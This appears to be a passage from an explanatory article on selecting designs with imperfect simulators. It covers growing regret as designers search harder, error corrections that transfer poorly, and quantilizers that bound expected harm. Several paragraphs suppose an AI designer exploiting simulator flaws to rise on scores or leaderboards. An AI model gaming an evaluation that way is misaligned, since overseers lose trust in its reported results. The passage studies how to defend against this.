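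Using the reference throughout a search works well only when the compute budget allows enough evaluations. A growth evaluation takes as much compute as 2.2 evaluations of the fast score, and searching the yeast library directly on growth removed 94% of the regret. A single-cell evaluation takes as much compute as 67 evaluations of the fast score. With the same budget, the search could run only about 32 single-cell evaluations, and in the yeast library it ended with worse designs than a search on the fast score. In one of the *E. coli* libraries, it ended with better designs than the fast-score search.

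Cautious objectives increased regret more often than they reduced it. These methods run several versions of the fast simulator with slightly different parameters and favor designs that do well even in the less favorable versions. Of 608 selections made this way, 137 increased regret, 61 reduced it and 410 made no difference.

The reason is that all the versions leave out the same effects. None of them models growth, so they can give very similar predictions for a design that slows the cell. The spread in their predictions had a median rank correlation of only 0.094 with how far designs fell short on the reference. Varying a simulator's known parameters, like rerunning it, reveals little about the physics it leaves out.

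### What evaluators should change

An evaluator who has learned how much to discount one designer's scores can't assume that the same discount will work for a stronger designer. Suppose a weaker designer tries 100 candidates per project. In the normal model, its winners fall short of their scores by 1.77 points on average. If the evaluator subtracts 1.77 points from the winners' scores for a designer that tries a million candidates, the adjusted scores will still be 1.67 points too high on average.

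Error makes up half of each winner's simulated lead over the average design, so halving that lead would be the right correction for both designers. But the share due to error changes if the stronger designer reaches unfamiliar designs or targets known flaws in the simulator.

Flynn's attempts to predict the fast simulator's errors show that a correction can transfer badly to other designs. A model trained on randomly chosen designs explained 52% to 97% of the variation in the errors on switching quality, but a median of 21% for the designs that optimizers returned. When the model was trained on the lower 90% of the fast simulator's scores and then used to correct the top 10%, it made the errors in the yeast library 34% larger than they were with no correction. The errors on growth were easier to predict, with a median of 74% explained for the optimizers' designs, though these tests involved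 at most 31 designs per library.

A new kind of design target can cause the same problem even if the designer stays the same. Xue and colleagues found that when the target was a surface that blocks a band of frequencies, searching on their surrogate alone did much worse than searching with an accurate solver. They suggest that surfaces that let a band through are more common in the design space, so the surrogate was trained on more of them.

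The simulator therefore has to improve along with the designer to keep disappointment the same. The next table shows how small the error must become, starting from a search of a thousand candidates with an error size of 1.

| Search | Disappointment if the error size stays at 1 | Error size that keeps disappointment at 2.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random candidates | 2.29 | 1.00 |
| A million random candidates | 3.44 | 0.77 |
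| Feedback search over 100 choices | 5.64 | 0.58 |

These reductions are modest because the errors in the model are normally distributed and independent of true value. A designer that seeks out the simulator's flaws could require much larger reductions. If the team can't improve the simulator, it has to spend more on reference evaluations of the designs it selects. The team also has to repeat any audit of winning designs when the designer changes.

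Simulated scores are also a doubtful way to compare AI designers. *ArtifactArena* (2026) has language models design robots that compete in a simulated arena, and warns that its leaderboard measures design and control in simulation, not real-world robotic capability. A model could rise in such a ranking by designing better robots or by exploiting the simulator. The project publishes the models' reasoning and design histories, which should make it easier to tell the two apart.

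### Limiting the search

Another approach is to limit how strongly the score influences the choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, an alternative to systems that maximize a score that may leave out something people care about.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of options, such as the designs that experienced engineers would propose. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of these at random. If the trusted source produces design $x$ with probability $\gamma(x)$, the quantilizer picks it with probability $\gamma(x)/q$ if it is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. For any cost $c(x)$ that can't be negative, the expected cost is therefore

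$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } q} \frac{\gamma(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x}\gamma(x)\,c(x).$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of a random design from the trusted source. This holds even if the score is badly wrong and nobody knows what the harm is.

The limit is most useful for rare, serious flaws. The earlier simulator, for example, is exact except on one design in 10,000, where it adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. The designs' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

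| Fraction kept | Chance of picking a flattering failure | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.65 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3.21 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 2.06 |

Choosing the candidate this simulator scored highest out of 100,000 gave an average true value of only 1.10. For ordinary errors, the limit is too loose to be useful. With normal errors of size 1, a random design's overestimate averages 0.40, counting underestimates as zero. At $q$ = 1% the limit is therefore 40 points, but the actual disappointment would be 1.88 if true values vary as much as the errors do.

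Choosing the best of $N$ designs from a trusted source has a similar guarantee, with $N$ in place of $1/q$, because the winner is one of only $N$ draws. For the same limit of 1,000, a quantilizer does slightly better in the normal model, with an average true value of 2.38, compared with 2.29 for the best of $N$.

This protection reduces performance. With normal errors, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% gets an average true value of 1.88, while the best of a million candidates would give 3.44. It also can't pick a design that the trusted source would never produce, which rules out much of what people want from a capable AI designer. If the source is the AI designer's own proposals, the guarantee is only as good as those proposals, and it is worthless if the designer often targets flaws in the simulator. Running the quantilizer fifty times and keeping the best-scoring result raises the limit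 fiftyfold.

Someone also has to choose $q$. In the table, 0.1% works best of the three fractions because flattering failures make up one design in 20,000. If they were ten times as common, keeping 0.1% would pick a failure about half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 reference evaluations with no failures, and few teams could run that many.
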